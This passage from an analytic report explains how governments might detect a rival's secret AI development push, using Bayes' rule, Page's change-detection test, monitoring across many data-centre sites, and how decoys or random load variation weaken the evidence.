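A government might instead wait until every source has passed its own threshold. In theory this is nearly as fast as pooling all the evidence, but Veeravalli and Banerjee report that this holds only at unreasonably low false-alarm rates. At moderate rates, even a scheme in which each sensor sends only a yes or no for each reading can do better. If an agency shares only its final verdict, its government may therefore be alerted later than necessary, because several weak suspicions could together have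 justified an earlier alert.

It is uncertain how much real agencies gain by combining methods. Koopmanschap and Barten write that this is hard to estimate from public information, even for the simpler task of finding hidden data centres.

### How likely a dash is after an alarm

An alarm from a good test can still be more likely wrong than right. Dashes are rare, so even a small error rate in ordinary periods can produce more alarms than the dashes do.

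Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. Express the chance of a dash as odds, so that a 1% chance is 1 to 99. Then

odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign in a dash ÷ chance of the sign without one).

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that a rival is in a dash. The analyst then sees a sign that occurs in 90% of dashes but also in 5% of ordinary periods. The sign is 18 times as likely in a dash as in an ordinary period, so the odds of a dash rise from 1:99 to 18:99, or about a 15% chance. A dash is now much more likely than before, but the sign is still probably a false alarm.

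| Chance of a dash beforehand | After one sign | After two independent signs | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% | 85% |

Two competent analysts can disagree sharply about the same sign because they started with different estimates. After seeing it, one who first put the chance of a dash at 10% would think a dash probable, while one who started at 0.1% would still think it very unlikely. More independent evidence brings their estimates closer, but a second sign with the same cause as the first should hardly change either estimate.

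The American detection system had raised 111 false alerts before the first Soviet nuclear test, so anyone going by that record alone would have expected the 112th to be false too. No comparable record exists for AI dashes, so any starting estimate is a judgement.

The chance of seeing a given sign is also hard to judge. *Additional research for plan a*, from the team behind the AI scenario AI 2040, reports that team members had different intuitions about secret AI projects and remain substantially uncertain.

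A low prior chance of a dash also affects the choice of G. If a dash happened once in ten years, a test with one false alarm per 1,000 days would produce three or four false alarms for every real one. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the observer would have to limit false alarms to one in 90 years. That would lengthen the delay in the daily example from 14 days to about 21, or from 55 days to 83 if the shift were half as large.

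### Watching many sites

An observer who watches every large data centre in a country has many more chances to be wrong. If an analyst ran a separate test at each of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's September 2026 catalogue, with one false alarm per 1,000 days at each, there would be a false alarm somewhere about every 12 days. Keeping the total to one per 1,000 days would require G = 86,000 at each site, which raises the delay to

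ln(86,000) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 23 days.

With 10,000 sites the delay would be 32 days. *A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical Networks* (2025) applies Page's test to the links in a fibre network and finds that the delay there also grows with the logarithm of the number of links.

If each site is tested separately, a rival could delay detection by spreading the extra work thinly across many sites. If the load at all 86 sites rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, each test would take more than six years to detect the rise. Combining the readings from all the sites could reveal it in about 16 days if the errors at different sites were independent. But a heatwave could raise cooling loads across the country and look much the same.

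The best test depends on whether the rival concentrates or spreads its effort. Halme and Koivunen compared six tests on 100 simulated streams of readings, varying the number of streams that changed from one to all 100 while keeping the total evidence constant. The tests that were fastest when very few streams changed lost their advantage as more did. An observer who doesn't know the rival's plan could run one test suited to concentrated effort and another suited to spread-out effort, but would have to accept somewhat more false alarms or set a slightly higher threshold.

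According to AI Frontiers, at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, and intelligence agencies probably cannot follow so many organisations and sites. But they may not have to examine every site equally often. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a method that skips readings while the calculated chance of a change is low. In tests with normally distributed readings, it more than halved the number of readings taken before the change and lengthened the delay in detecting it by less than 10%. Satellite operators could use a similar rule to reserve images for sites that already look suspicious.

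### Ordinary business changes and decoys

Page's test detects a change in the readings, whatever the cause. A developer may launch a popular product, replace old chips or take on a large customer, and its load will rise as it might in a dash. More measurements of the load would make the analyst surer that it rose, but not why. If ordinary business causes such a rise once a year and a dash causes one every ten years, about one in 11 confirmed rises comes from a dash.

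The analyst then needs a different kind of evidence, such as staff movements or customers' experiences. After establishing the innocent explanation, the analyst also has to reset what counts as normal, or the test will keep raising alarms about a product launched months ago.

A rival can use the same ambiguity deliberately. It could vary its load at random for months to make real changes harder to detect. If this doubled the standard deviation of the readings, I would fall to a quarter of its value and the delay would quadruple, from 14 days to 55. The rival could also stage false signs repeatedly until the observer raised the alarm threshold or stopped taking such signs seriously.

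A rival might use false information to hide its progress, or to exaggerate it and waste an opponent's time. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap to collect but flood the information environment with disinformation and noise. If so, observers would get more readings but learn less from each.

A cheap decoy can make a sign much less informative. The sign in the earlier example was useful because it appeared in only 5% of ordinary periods. If a rival staged it often enough to raise that to 50%, the ratio would fall from 18 to 1.8. By Bayes' rule, an observer who initially put the chance of a dash at 1% would then put it at less than 2% after seeing the sign, even if the sign was real.
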